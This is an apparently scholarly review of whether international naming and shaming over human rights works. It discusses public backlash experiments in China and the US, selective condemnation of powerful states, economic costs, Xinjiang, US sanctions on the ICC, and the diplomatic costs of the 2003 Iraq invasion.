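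Snyder thinks shaming is least likely to backfire when it targets specific conduct, comes from inside the group, avoids criticizing popular attitudes, and pressures the violator's associates as well as the violator. This is consistent with *For better or worse*, which found that balanced reports had better results. By the same reasoning, criticism of a secret prison should cause less anger than criticism of a religious custom, since few citizens see the prison as part of who they are. But much of Snyder's argument comes from research on individuals and small groups, so surveys are needed to test whether whole publics react this way.

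### Experiments on the Chinese public

The Chinese Communist Party sometimes tells its citizens about foreign criticism. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, found that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. The paper preferred to report criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense. He suspected that the Party published this criticism because it made people more satisfied with their government.

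In February 2016 he tested the idea on 1,200 Chinese internet users. Some read a statement in which an American spokeswoman said that the Chinese government must improve women's rights. Others read the same statement from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, the American criticism reduced agreement that women's rights in China were not good enough by about 6.6 percentage points, and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism did not change people's views of women's rights. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride.

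At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When he asked about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. This supports Snyder's view that people were defending their nation. But everyone who had read the American criticism also read the added sentence, so some of the change may have come from irritation wearing off or from being asked twice.

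In everyday life people can often avoid news they dislike. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, took this into account in a survey of 1,163 Chinese people in June 2021. He first asked whether they would rather read an article about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one about foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, or one about monster movies. He then randomly gave each person either the article about the condemnation or the one about movies, whatever they had chosen.

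About a third chose the criticism. They were less nationalist than the rest, and reading it had little effect on them. Among those who had preferred another article, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points, and made them 5.2 points more likely to call China democratic. It barely changed their views of China's COVID-19 policies. Even as they apparently rallied around the government, they became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into its early response.

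These results suggest that experiments in which everyone has to read the criticism exaggerate the backlash to stories that only interested people would find. But such experiments may be a good guide to what happens when a government puts a foreign accusation on every front page, as the Chinese government can.

### Experiments on the American public

Americans reacted quite differently in the experiments on the Paris climate agreement reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz 2022). In the first, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States had pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Depending on the version they read, the country then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5%, or kept its promise in full. Half of them also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

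| What the United States did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Shaming mattered when the government had done part of what it promised, probably because people were unsure whether to give it credit. Few approved of doing nothing, even without foreign criticism. A government that went from a 5% cut to full compliance would gain only 9 points of approval without shaming, but about 30 if other countries shamed it only for falling short. Shaming lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so it did not only affect people who already favored climate action.

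Tingley and Tomz then tested two government responses. Apologizing and promising to do more reduced the damage from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries to stop meddling reduced it only to 16. Defiance helped with Republicans and independents, but it backfired with Democrats, so a president who needs only Republican support might still choose it.

In their last experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, they varied who did the shaming. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points, and it made no reliable difference whether the critics were American allies. This doesn't necessarily contradict Terman, because the non-allies were unnamed countries, and most countries that aren't American allies aren't rivals either. The African Union was not a rival of China, and its criticism caused no backlash there. The result might have been different if respondents had read that China had called their country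 shameful.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. Gruffydd-Jones's 2026 review lists several in which criticism made people less satisfied with their government's conduct and several in which it produced a backlash, including Greenhill and Reiter's (2022) on the Convention Against Torture. In a 2025 experiment, criticism from outside Israel made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights. The results probably depend on the country, the issue and whether people see the critic as hostile. An accusation of missing an emissions target is less personal than one of mistreating women or an occupied population.

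### The rewards for condemning others

Bassan-Nygate found that governments can win substantial approval at home by condemning others. In the first of her two experiments, 1,200 people read about a foreign country that violated human rights and kept doing so whatever the United States did. Those told that the United States had condemned the country at the UN rated their government's handling of the matter at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 3 among the others. They also rated their government's respect for human rights 1.7 points higher, and they opposed torture in the United States slightly less, at 5.6 instead of 5.8.

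In the second experiment, 3,000 people also read whether the offending country was an ally. Condemnation raised approval by about 1.4 points overall, and by slightly more when the target was an ally. Voters therefore don't seem to be what stops leaders from criticizing allies. Leaders are more likely to be deterred by the ally's retaliation, such as the economic measures Saudi Arabia threatened over Khashoggi. The effect on attitudes to torture was weaker this time, was statistically significant only with additional controls, and appeared mainly when the target was not an ally. It is too fragile to show that condemning others makes a public tolerant of abuse.

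Targets can reduce these rewards by answering back. Chow and Levin found that Americans became less supportive of their government's position, and of punishing the target, when the target accused the United States of similar faults. Búzás and Bassan-Nygate (2024), in *Race, shaming, and international human rights*, report that governments could recover some but not all of their lost support by shaming their critics over race in return. Plain defiance works better for a friendly state. *Does defiance work?* found that it increased American support for Japan but not for China, and that it weakened support for the local people whose rights were in dispute.

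### Does angry opinion become harsher policy?

Most of these experiments recorded what people thought a few minutes after reading a paragraph. For a backlash to harm anyone, the change in opinion has to last and the government has to act on it.

Some evidence suggests that the change can outlast a survey. President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, and in the five days afterward, Chinese people with above-average patriotism were over 11 points more likely to believe that their country was democratic. Public opinion can also influence policy in China. Gruffydd-Jones cites research that credits public anger over wrongful executions for reforms that accompanied a 75% fall in death-penalty convictions between 2002 and 2013. If foreign criticism makes people less likely to complain, it could slow such reforms. But he also cites two studies in which, in the year after foreign shaming, people became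 less likely to believe that their government respected human rights. This is the opposite of a backlash, and the studies cover many more countries.

Governments sometimes make concessions even as their public rallies behind them. China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, in September 1993, six months before his sentence ended. Gruffydd-Jones notes that this was nine days before the vote on the 2000 Olympics, which Beijing was shortlisted to host. Beijing lost to Sydney, and the police detained Wei again the following spring. China also works hard to suppress condemnation abroad because, according to ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, the government wants its people to see that the rest of the world accepts it. The Party seems to find some foreign criticism useful and some dangerous.

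Evidence that condemnation makes governments behave worse comes mostly from individual cases, such as Uganda and Russia. By Aloisi's account, Terman argues that Russia's law against homosexuality before the 2014 Winter Olympics strengthened Vladimir Putin's hold on power. But both governments had their own reasons to want such laws, and nobody knows what they would have done if foreigners had said nothing.

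Broader tests give less support to the idea. The lottery-based comparisons of UN reviews found no sign of a human rights backlash across a wide range of measures, though they test only routine scrutiny. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers* (2021), Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined the related claim that governments respond to pressure over one abuse by committing more of another. They argued that a fall in one abuse and a rise in another after the same campaign do not prove this, because the campaign may have affected each directly. They reanalyzed two prominent findings of this kind and judged the evidence weak in both. Hafner-Burton's suggestion that some governments use terror to offset their political reforms likewise needs evidence that the reforms prompted the terror, not only that both followed condemnation.

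Public backlash against condemnation is well established in some settings, particularly when a rival criticizes a nation whose people are proud of it. It is much less certain that this backlash makes governments more abusive. The more common harm may be that leaders who would have ignored the criticism anyway face no consequences for doing so.

### Rivals, dependants and equals

Much of the criticism a great power receives comes from rivals, and it can dismiss them as hostile. Many other states depend on it for aid, arms or protection, so they have reason to stay silent. Terman and Voeten cite an African diplomat who said he would think twice about criticizing donors such as the United States and Britain. They also expected that a state that depends on another for aid or arms would have little influence over it, because only the stronger partner can credibly threaten to end the relationship.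 But they add that strong states value these relationships too, so criticism from a dependent state may still have some influence.

Critics have the best chance of influencing a great power when they are friends it needs and can risk offending it. The United States has had several such friends, including Britain, Germany and Japan, while China has few. If a great power becomes so strong that its friends depend on it entirely, they risk more by criticizing it and have less leverage over it.

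A rival's criticism may still affect opinion in other countries. In the American survey experiment in *Champions and pariahs*, one country's criticism of another damaged the target's image among people in a third country, though the effect varied with the relations among the three countries. A government that defies its critics could therefore gain support at home but lose it among people in countries it may later ask for help.

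Domestic pressure may work differently in the United States and China. Americans in the climate experiments held their government to a promise when foreigners complained, even foreigners who were not allies. Chinese citizens became more satisfied after American criticism, and their government has considerable control over which criticism reaches them. A critic in Washington who wants to avoid helping the Party would do better to blame named officials rather than the Chinese nation.

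## Are powerful states condemned less, and do they pay less for it?

Rights groups publish more about powerful states than about most others, but governments tend to be more lenient with them. The financial losses that follow condemnation fall mainly on countries that depend on foreign money.

### Campaigners watch the powerful closely

Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, counted what Amnesty International published about each country from 1986 to 2000, a total of 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases. The United States topped the press release list with 136, and China and the United Kingdom were in the top seven. North Korea, which had the worst possible average score for abuses such as torture and killing, was not in the top ten. Of the ten countries with the deadliest wars, only Rwanda was in the top ten.

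They then estimated the effect of wealth, controlling for a country's abuses, wars, media coverage and other features. Each extra point on a five-point scale of terror went with 70 to 80% more press releases. Larger economies also drew modestly more. By these estimates, an economy would have to be 27 to 100 times larger to attract as many extra press releases as one more point on the terror scale. The American economy was more than 100 times the size of most African ones, so the effect could still be considerable. Wealth had no reliable effect on the longer background reports, and population made no difference to either.

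Staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch told Ron and colleagues that they focused on powerful states partly because others copy them. One Amnesty manager said, "The fish stinks from the head." A manager at Human Rights Watch thought American conduct at Guantánamo lowered standards everywhere far more than similar conduct by China or Egypt. Amnesty staff also wanted to answer critics in poorer countries who accused them of bias.

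Information is also easier to get in some countries than in others. Amnesty criticized the United States 67 times in 2000 and North Korea four times, although North Korea was holding about 200,000 political prisoners in camps. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming* (Park 2015) analyzed nearly 40,000 reports from more than 90 organizations and attributes such gaps to how the organizations learn about abuses. Many depended on local activists and other third parties, and these organizations heard most from countries where such people could work freely. Organizations that dealt directly with governments concentrated on the worst abusers, but criticized them less harshly because they needed access.

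A great power can therefore reduce the criticism it receives by closing itself to investigators. The United States is too open to do this, and the media cover its abuses. In spring 2005 Amnesty published a report criticizing many governments. According to *What shapes the west's human rights focus?* (Ron, Ramos and Rodgers, 2006), the media focused on what it said about the United States and Guantánamo. American officials were furious. The United States may still be powerful enough to ignore such criticism.

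### Governments are more careful

The UN Commission on Human Rights consisted of governments, which decided each year which countries to investigate and condemn. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten examined its choices from 1977 to 2001 in *The Politics of Shame* (2006). During the Cold War, power and political ties did much to protect a country from condemnation. Afterward, the Commission's choices followed actual abuses more closely, but China still escaped condemnation. For most of the 1990s it blocked resolutions about its record with motions to take no action. When one of these motions failed in 1995, the resolution itself lost by a single vote.

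Governments also choose which abuses to raise. Terman and Joshua Byun (2022) studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on each other's human rights records. They found that governments tend to confront rivals about sensitive subjects, such as political repression, and friends about safer ones, such as the welfare of women and children. A powerful state with many friends will therefore hear from them mostly about problems it can address without weakening its hold on power, while criticism of abuses such as secret prisons will come mostly from rivals.

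International organizations are similarly selective. Squatrito, Lundgren and Sommerer (2019), in *Shaming by international organizations*, searched the decisions of 27 organizations from 1980 to 2015 for words such as "condemns" and "deplores". They found more than 3,000 condemnations. The UN General Assembly issued 55% of them. The Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of 57 states, issued 31%, mostly against non-members such as Israel and India. It condemned its own members only a handful of times.

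Great powers including the United States, the Soviet Union and France received condemnations, but far fewer than Israel and apartheid South Africa. The General Assembly has also become less willing to name targets. Condemnations with no specified target rose from 12% of its total in the 1980s to 62% in the most recent years of the study. Some of these concern widespread problems with no single culprit, such as racism. In others, the Assembly avoids naming a government for strategic reasons, and an unnamed government risks little damage to its reputation. In the Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

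Independent experts might treat states more equally. Kahn-Nisser (2018), in *When the targets are members and donors*, tested this with the UN Committee against Torture, whose members are legal experts, not government representatives. The committee reviews countries that have ratified the torture convention, so it cannot simply skip the powerful ones. Kahn-Nisser used software to count the positive points and points of concern listed in each of its reports.

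Countries that voted with the United States in the General Assembly received more positive points for each negative one. Voting with China or Russia made no such difference. Kahn-Nisser suggests that UN officials are anxious to keep their largest donor committed. The UN human rights office has said that it depends on voluntary contributions for 60% of the cost of work it is obliged to do. In several versions of the analysis, more repressive countries also received better reports.

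But the evidence for this motive is indirect. Most of the estimates are only weakly significant, and Kahn-Nisser warns against reading them as causal. Governments that vote with Washington may also cooperate more with the committee, giving it more to praise. *Contextualizing Donors' Interests* (Kahn-Nisser 2022), a later study of America's trade partners, argues that any favoritism depends on whether the donor has an interest in the policy area under review.

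### What condemnation costs in aid, trade and investment

A country that depends on foreign lenders can lose money after condemnation. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), Lebovic and Voeten found that countries condemned by the UN Commission later received considerably less aid from multilateral lenders, especially the World Bank. Direct aid from other governments did not fall overall. They argue that governments can punish an abuser through the World Bank without damaging their own relations with that country.

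*UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (Adhikari 2021) examined how Western donors responded when the Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission in 2006, condemned a recipient country. Donors sent more of their aid through non-governmental groups, particularly when the abuses received more media coverage, but did not cut aid to the government itself. This change might bother a ruler who steals aid more than one who wants clinics built.

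Neither response would have much effect on a great power. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder and does not borrow from it. China does borrow, but it could easily manage without the money. In 2019, when China's economy was worth about $14 trillion, the Bank responded to complaints about a $50 million loan for vocational schools in Xinjiang by reducing the scope of the project.

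Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, examined trade from 1990 to 2008. They used "gravity" models, which predict how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and then looked for shortfalls. Abuse reduced a country's exports only when human rights groups drew attention to it, and the loss grew with the amount of attention. Even publicized abuse had no effect on exports to countries with similarly bad records.

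A condemned exporter can therefore sell to other abusers instead. The damage also depends on how much the country exports. Suppose that rights-respecting customers buy 60% of a country's exports and cut their purchases by 5% after a campaign. If exports are worth 60% of its gross domestic product (GDP), as in some small manufacturing countries, it loses sales worth 1.8% of GDP. For China, whose exports of goods are worth about a fifth of GDP, the loss would be 0.6%. For the United States, with exports of about 11% of GDP, it would be 0.3%. The 5% is invented, but for any given cut, the small country would lose three times as large a share of its GDP as China and more than five times as large a share as the United States. Large countries also have more customers at home who can buy what foreigners refuse.

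Customers may also need what a large country sells. Around 2020, factories in Xinjiang made nearly half the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, and the region grew about a fifth of the world's cotton. A foreign buyer could replace a shirt factory much more easily than it could replace a supplier of that size.

A great power's big market also protects it. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trading terms with the United States conditional on progress in human rights. A year later he renewed them and dropped the condition, although he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress. American companies had lobbied hard against losing the Chinese market. A poorer country with a smaller market would have had fewer companies lobbying for it.

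Studies of foreign investment have reached similar conclusions. Colin Barry, Chad Clay and Michael Flynn (2013) found that developing countries received less foreign direct investment (money that companies put into businesses they control abroad) when human rights groups shamed them. Krishna Vadlamannati, Nicole Janz and Øyvind Berntsen (2018) found a similar association for condemnation by the UN's human rights bodies. Companies may fear for their own reputations, or they may take the criticism as a warning of unrest.

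Losing foreign investors does less harm to a country with plenty of savings of its own. Investors are also reluctant to leave a market they expect to grow. China attracted a record of over $300 billion in foreign direct investment in 2021, when Western governments condemned it over Xinjiang and imposed sanctions. Investment then fell very sharply, but the causes included pandemic lockdowns, higher American interest rates and raids on foreign consulting firms, so shaming may have contributed little to the fall.

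All these studies describe average effects, which could hide a larger loss for one company or region. The bans on imports from Xinjiang were designed to cause that kind of loss.

### Xinjiang

From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in camps without trial. In August 2018 a member of a UN committee cited reports that the camps held about a million people. China first denied that the camps existed and then described them as vocational training centers. Researchers found the camps in satellite images and government construction tenders. Journalists published leaked official documents in 2019 and thousands of police photographs of detainees in 2022.

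Governments split over the evidence. In July 2019, 22 countries, nearly all Western, signed a letter criticizing China. Another 37, including Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, then signed one praising its record. The Organization of Islamic Cooperation, which had often condemned the treatment of Muslims elsewhere, had commended China that March for the care it gave its Muslim citizens.

On August 31, 2022, minutes before her term ended, the UN human rights chief Michelle Bachelet published her office's assessment, which concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments then asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the findings, not to condemn China or open an investigation. On October 6 the Council rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

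Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal voted with China, and Somalia was the only Muslim-majority country to vote for the debate. India, Brazil and Mexico abstained. Many of the governments that voted with China had borrowed from it or hoped for its investment, but that does not prove that money decided the vote. Some of them oppose any resolution about a single country because they could be the subject of the next one.

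Western governments also acted on their own. In July 2020 the United States sanctioned Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party chief in Xinjiang and a member of the party's national leadership. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada joined it in sanctioning several lower-ranking officials and a security agency. The EU's sanctions, which did not include Chen, were its first on China over human rights since the arms embargo that followed the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

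The strongest measure was the American Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022. Customs officers must assume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labor, and must keep it out unless the importer proves otherwise. In the law's first three years they stopped shipments worth about $3.7 billion, some of which they later released. That is equal to roughly 0.3% of the well over $1 trillion of goods the United States imported from China in those years. The $3.7 billion leaves out orders that companies never placed because of the law, which could be worth much more. The EU has passed its own ban on goods made with forced labor, but it applies only from December 2027.

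Xinjiang's foreign trade, meanwhile, grew by more than 40% in 2023, mostly through business with Central Asia. Much of this trade is in goods from other parts of China that pass through the region, so the growth does not show that sanctioned factories prospered. But it fits the pattern Peterson and colleagues found, in which condemned exporters lose little trade with countries that have poor human rights records themselves.

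China also retaliated against its critics. Within hours of the EU's sanctions in 2021, it sanctioned ten Europeans, including five members of the European Parliament, and a leading German research institute on China. Chinese shoppers boycotted the clothing company H&M, which had expressed concern about forced labor in Xinjiang, and online stores removed its products. H&M's sales in China fell by about a quarter that spring.

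The European Parliament responded to this retaliation by refusing to consider an investment agreement that China had spent seven years negotiating with the EU until China lifted its sanctions on members of the Parliament. China did so in April 2025, when it wanted better relations with Europe during its trade war with the United States. The abuse in Xinjiang had not prevented the EU from concluding the agreement in December 2020, but China's sanctions on Europe's own politicians stopped its ratification a few months later.

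Conditions in Xinjiang have changed, but it is hard to call the result a success. In December 2019 Chinese officials announced that everyone in the training centers had "graduated". Journalists who visited later found that many camps had closed or changed use, and that there were fewer street checkpoints. But the courts had sent many people to ordinary prisons. Human Rights Watch, citing official figures, reports that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged more than half a million people between 2017 and 2021. According to a leaked list, nearly one person in 25 in one county was in prison.

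In August 2024 the UN human rights office reported that many of the laws and policies it had criticized in Xinjiang were still in place. A year later the US State Department concluded that genocide and crimes against humanity had continued there during 2024.

Foreign pressure may have contributed to closing the camps. They had become an embarrassment, and prison sentences were easier to defend as normal law enforcement. But the camps were also expensive, and the government may always have meant them to be temporary. Most of the sanctions came after China announced the "graduations", so they cannot explain the announcement.

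China made one more definite concession around the end of 2018, when, according to the Kazakh government, it agreed to let more than 2,000 ethnic Kazakhs give up their Chinese citizenship and move to Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had avoided criticizing China publicly and negotiated in private, while activists there publicized the cases of missing relatives. This is consistent with Terman's view that governments give more to friends than to rivals. The concession was also small for China, since the Kazakhs were leaving and the policy toward the Uyghurs stayed the same.

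### Punishing the critics

Great powers can also retaliate against the people and institutions that condemn them, as the United States can by withholding money. Kahn-Nisser notes that in 2008 the Bush administration announced it would deduct the US share of the Human Rights Council's budget from its UN contribution because it thought the Council was unfair to an American ally. In 2017 the United States announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, for similar reasons. Most countries could make the same threats, but few contribute enough for those threats to cause concern.

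A state can also skip a review of its human rights record. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would not take part in its Universal Periodic Review. American officials argued that attending would endorse a Human Rights Council that ignored the world's worst abusers. On November 7 the Council met without them and postponed the review. Israel had been the first country to miss its review, in January 2013, but it returned that October. A government that stays away avoids having to answer other governments in public, though campaigners can still publish their evidence.

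Sanctions on individuals are harsher. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer who reports to the UN on human rights in the Palestinian territories. She had accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and American companies of profiting from it. UN rapporteurs are unpaid experts with no government department to protect them when a superpower objects to their work.

The United States has used the same tactic against the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In March 2020 the court's judges authorized an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. That September the Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said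 he would focus on crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give the American part of the case lower priority. He cited limited resources, but he also had good reason to expect that another case against Americans would bring the sanctions back.

The US sanctions came back anyway, mainly because of Israel. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister. President Trump authorized new sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of the year they covered eleven of the court's officials, including Khan and eight judges. The administration sanctioned three of those judges for their part in authorizing the Afghanistan investigation five years earlier.

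These sanctions freeze any property that the people on the list have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. They also have effects far outside the United States, because banks and technology companies around the world depend on the American market. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, described losing the use of credit cards and accounts with American companies while living in Europe. Russia also retaliated against the court, putting Khan on a wanted list after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but it could not cut off a judge in The Hague from his credit card.

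Retaliation has not always silenced the critics. At the end of 2025 the warrants for Netanyahu and Putin were still in force, and Albanese was still publishing reports. It is much harder to see whether retaliation has deterred prosecutors from bringing other cases.

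## What did the 2003 invasion of Iraq cost the United States?

In September 2002 President George W. Bush asked the United Nations to act against Iraq, which he accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction. The Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to disarm but never authorized war. In March 2003 France, Germany and Russia declared that they would not let a resolution authorizing force pass, and France and Russia each had a veto. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft resolution. On March 20 American troops invaded anyway, with British, Australian and Polish forces, and Baghdad fell within three weeks.

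Three major powers opposed the war but did not stop it, which fits Grant and Keohane's judgment that the United States was then largely immune from sanctions. Condemnation could still have harmed the United States by leading governments to give it less help or foreigners to stop buying its goods.

### A steep fall and a quick recovery

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly asks people around the world whether they have a favorable view of the United States. The table compares scores from 2002 and 2008. *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism* (Keohane and Katzenstein, 2005) lists the 2002 scores, and the 2008 scores come from a Pew survey (2008) and Pew's *Global Public Opinion in the Bush Years (2001-2008)* (2008).

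| Country | Favorable view of the US, 2002 | Favorable view of the US, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75% | 53% |
| Japan | 72% | 50% |
| Mexico | 64% | 47% |
| France | 63% | 42% |
| Germany | 61% | 31% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 37% |
| South Korea | 53% | 70% |
| Turkey | 30% | 12% |

Much of the fall in Europe came early. By March 2004 the score had fallen to 58% in Britain, 38% in Germany and 37% in France. In an interview for Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Book uncovers layers of anti-U.S. sentiment* (2007), Keohane mainly blamed the Iraq war and the Bush administration's other policies. He worried less about losing cooperation in the short term than about critical opinion hardening into distrust that might outlast a change of policy.

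A Pew survey described in Global Issues' *U.S.: Obama Restores U.S. Intl Image to Pre-Bush Era* (2009) found that American standing had returned almost everywhere to near its level before Bush took office, though the gains were much smaller in the Islamic world. Barack Obama had been president for only six months, and about 130,000 American troops were still in Iraq, so people abroad were apparently responding to a new president as much as to any change in Iraq. The recovery did not last in Europe, where people again had a very unfavorable view of the United States by early 2026, according to *Does the Decline of US Soft Power Matter?* (Slaughter, 2026).

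### Did governments with hostile publics refuse to help?

*In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) provides the best evidence that foreign opinion harmed the United States. It uses Gallup International surveys, carried out in 58 countries between June 2002 and May 2003, that asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's own country. Each country's score is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative answers. Scores ranged from −0.56 in France and Vietnam to 0.79 in Albania, where many people were grateful for the American-led war on behalf of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo.

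They compared these scores with three things the United States wanted from other governments in 2003: troops for Iraq, agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and support on 14 UN General Assembly votes that the State Department considered important. The United States sometimes threatened to cut military aid to governments that refused the court agreements.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi expected opinion to matter most on issues the public noticed, because leaders can safely ignore voters who aren't paying attention. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles about the Iraq war as about the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as about the General Assembly.

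The first two columns of figures below compare the 29 countries with the worst opinions of American policy and the 29 with the best. The last column gives estimates of what happens as opinion improves from one standard deviation below the average to one above. These estimates control for eleven other features of each country, including its alliances, wealth, trade with the United States, American aid and whether it had troops in Afghanistan.

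| Outcome in 2003 | Worse opinions | Better opinions | Estimated change with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Court agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% to 5.6% |
| UN votes matching the US | 52% | 51% | 47.5% to 55.8% |

All three effects are statistically significant with controls, but only the effect on troops is large. The improvement in UN voting is about one vote out of 14.

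Public opinion may help explain why Bulgaria supported the invasion and Turkey did not, although the leaders of both countries wanted to help. In Bulgaria, 28% of people thought American policy harmed their country, most of the rest had no strong view, and parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none. In Turkey, 66% thought American policy was harmful, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote against the war. Parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, even though the United States had promised $26 billion in return.

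Canada, Britain and Australia had all sent troops to Afghanistan and considered joining the war in Iraq. In January 2003, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 12 percentage points in Britain, 20 in Australia and 31 in Canada. Only Canada stayed out of the war, and Goldsmith and Horiuchi cite research that attributes much of that decision to opposition in Quebec.

### How much weight can 58 countries bear?

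Goldsmith and Horiuchi estimated the effect of opinion on troops with a probit model, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient on opinion is 1.90 without controls and 10.26 with them. Part of this increase occurs because probit coefficients are scaled to the variation that the model leaves unexplained, and so tend to grow when controls explain more of the outcome.

Without controls, the same improvement in opinion raises the model's predicted chance of sending troops from about 20% to 57%. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on the controls, but the model implies that a low-scoring and otherwise average country would almost never take part only when they are included.

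The data are too limited to support that claim. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and the model uses twelve variables to explain which ones. That is fewer than two troop-sending countries per variable, when a common rule of thumb is at least ten. One of the controls also has a strange result. Countries whose alliances most resembled America's were less likely to send troops, after accounting for NATO membership and the other variables.

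The controls may also leave out important influences. Sixteen of the countries with better opinions sent troops, and five of them (Bulgaria, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) had been invited to join NATO in November 2002. The controls account for NATO membership but not for waiting to join. Fear of Russia could have made people in these countries like the United States and also made their governments eager to please it.

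The outcome measure is crude too. Britain, which contributed about 46,000 personnel to the invasion, counts the same as Iceland, which has no army and sent a couple of bomb disposal experts. If governments were responding to voters, opinion should also have mattered more in democracies. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no such difference, although they caution that their sample was small.

The result for troops held up in both of the paper's own checks. The first used only surveys from before the invasion. The second, which covered just 25 countries, predicted views of American policy from how much people generally liked the United States and Americans in 2002. The result for court agreements lost statistical significance in both checks, and the result for UN voting lost it in the second. The UN voting result looks especially doubtful because voting had no relationship with opinion without the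 controls. France, with the lowest opinion score, voted with the United States 67% of the time, while the Philippines, with one of the highest, did so 25% of the time.

Public hostility therefore probably kept some governments out of Iraq, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The surveys also don't distinguish a damaged reputation from simple opposition to the war. Someone who told a pollster in January 2003 that American policy was bad for Turkey may have been thinking of the coming invasion of neighboring Iraq.

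### Little sign of damage in ordinary diplomacy

Keohane and Katzenstein considered this distinction crucial. If people oppose a war, their government may stay out of it and still cooperate on everything else. But a broader loss of reputation should make the United States less persuasive on other subjects. They looked for signs of this and found direct consequences "surprisingly hard to identify".

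NATO began planning its mission in Afghanistan in late 2002, as anti-American feeling was rising, and took command there in August 2003. All its members, including France and Germany, contributed troops. Trade disputes between Europe and the United States were no more serious than usual. In November 2004 France, Germany and Russia joined Iraq's other main creditors in agreeing to cancel about 80% of the country's debt to them. In 2005 European governments accepted Paul Wolfowitz, an architect of the Iraq war, as president of the World Bank.

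Keohane and Katzenstein also compared opinion with membership of the "coalition of the willing", the list of countries that supported the invasion. Among democracies, the median favorable score was 72% for members and 63% for the others. They judged the relationship slight at most. But the list is a poor measure of help, since many of its 49 countries sent no troops and it included Turkey. This may explain why Goldsmith and Horiuchi, who counted only troops, found a stronger relationship.

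Keohane and Katzenstein's discussion of the criminal court relied on research by the political scientist Judith Kelley. None of the 27 countries that had joined the court and had a strong commitment to the rule of law agreed to shield Americans from it. Among court members with Pew scores, public opinion of the United States was more favorable in countries that agreed (73%) than in those that did not (62%). But the countries that agreed were also less democratic, and opinion had no significant effect in Kelley's analysis of 36 countries.

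Keohane and Katzenstein saw stronger effects at particular moments. In July 2002 Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, looked likely to lose that September's election. He campaigned against an invasion of Iraq, ruling out German participation even with UN approval, and narrowly won. But his government let American forces use their bases in Germany and fly over the country.

Turkey's refusal did more harm to American plans. Its parliament voted 264 to 250 in favor of admitting the troops on March 1, 2003, but with 19 abstentions the motion fell three votes short of the required majority. Ships carrying equipment for an American division had to leave the Turkish coast and sail to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, later argued that a northern attack would have weakened the insurgency, though he had an interest in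 blaming something other than his own planning.

Even in Turkey, the motives were mixed. Keohane and Katzenstein mention divisions in the ruling party, the army's failure to support the plan openly, and fear that the war would create an independent Kurdistan. That October, parliament voted to send Turkish troops to Iraq, although most Turks still objected. The troops never went because Iraqi leaders did not want them.

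Keohane and Katzenstein raise the possibility that a government may stop making requests it expects its allies to refuse. If American officials abandoned plans because their allies' voters would never accept them, a study of how allies answered American requests would miss that damage, and the total loss could be larger than the study showed.

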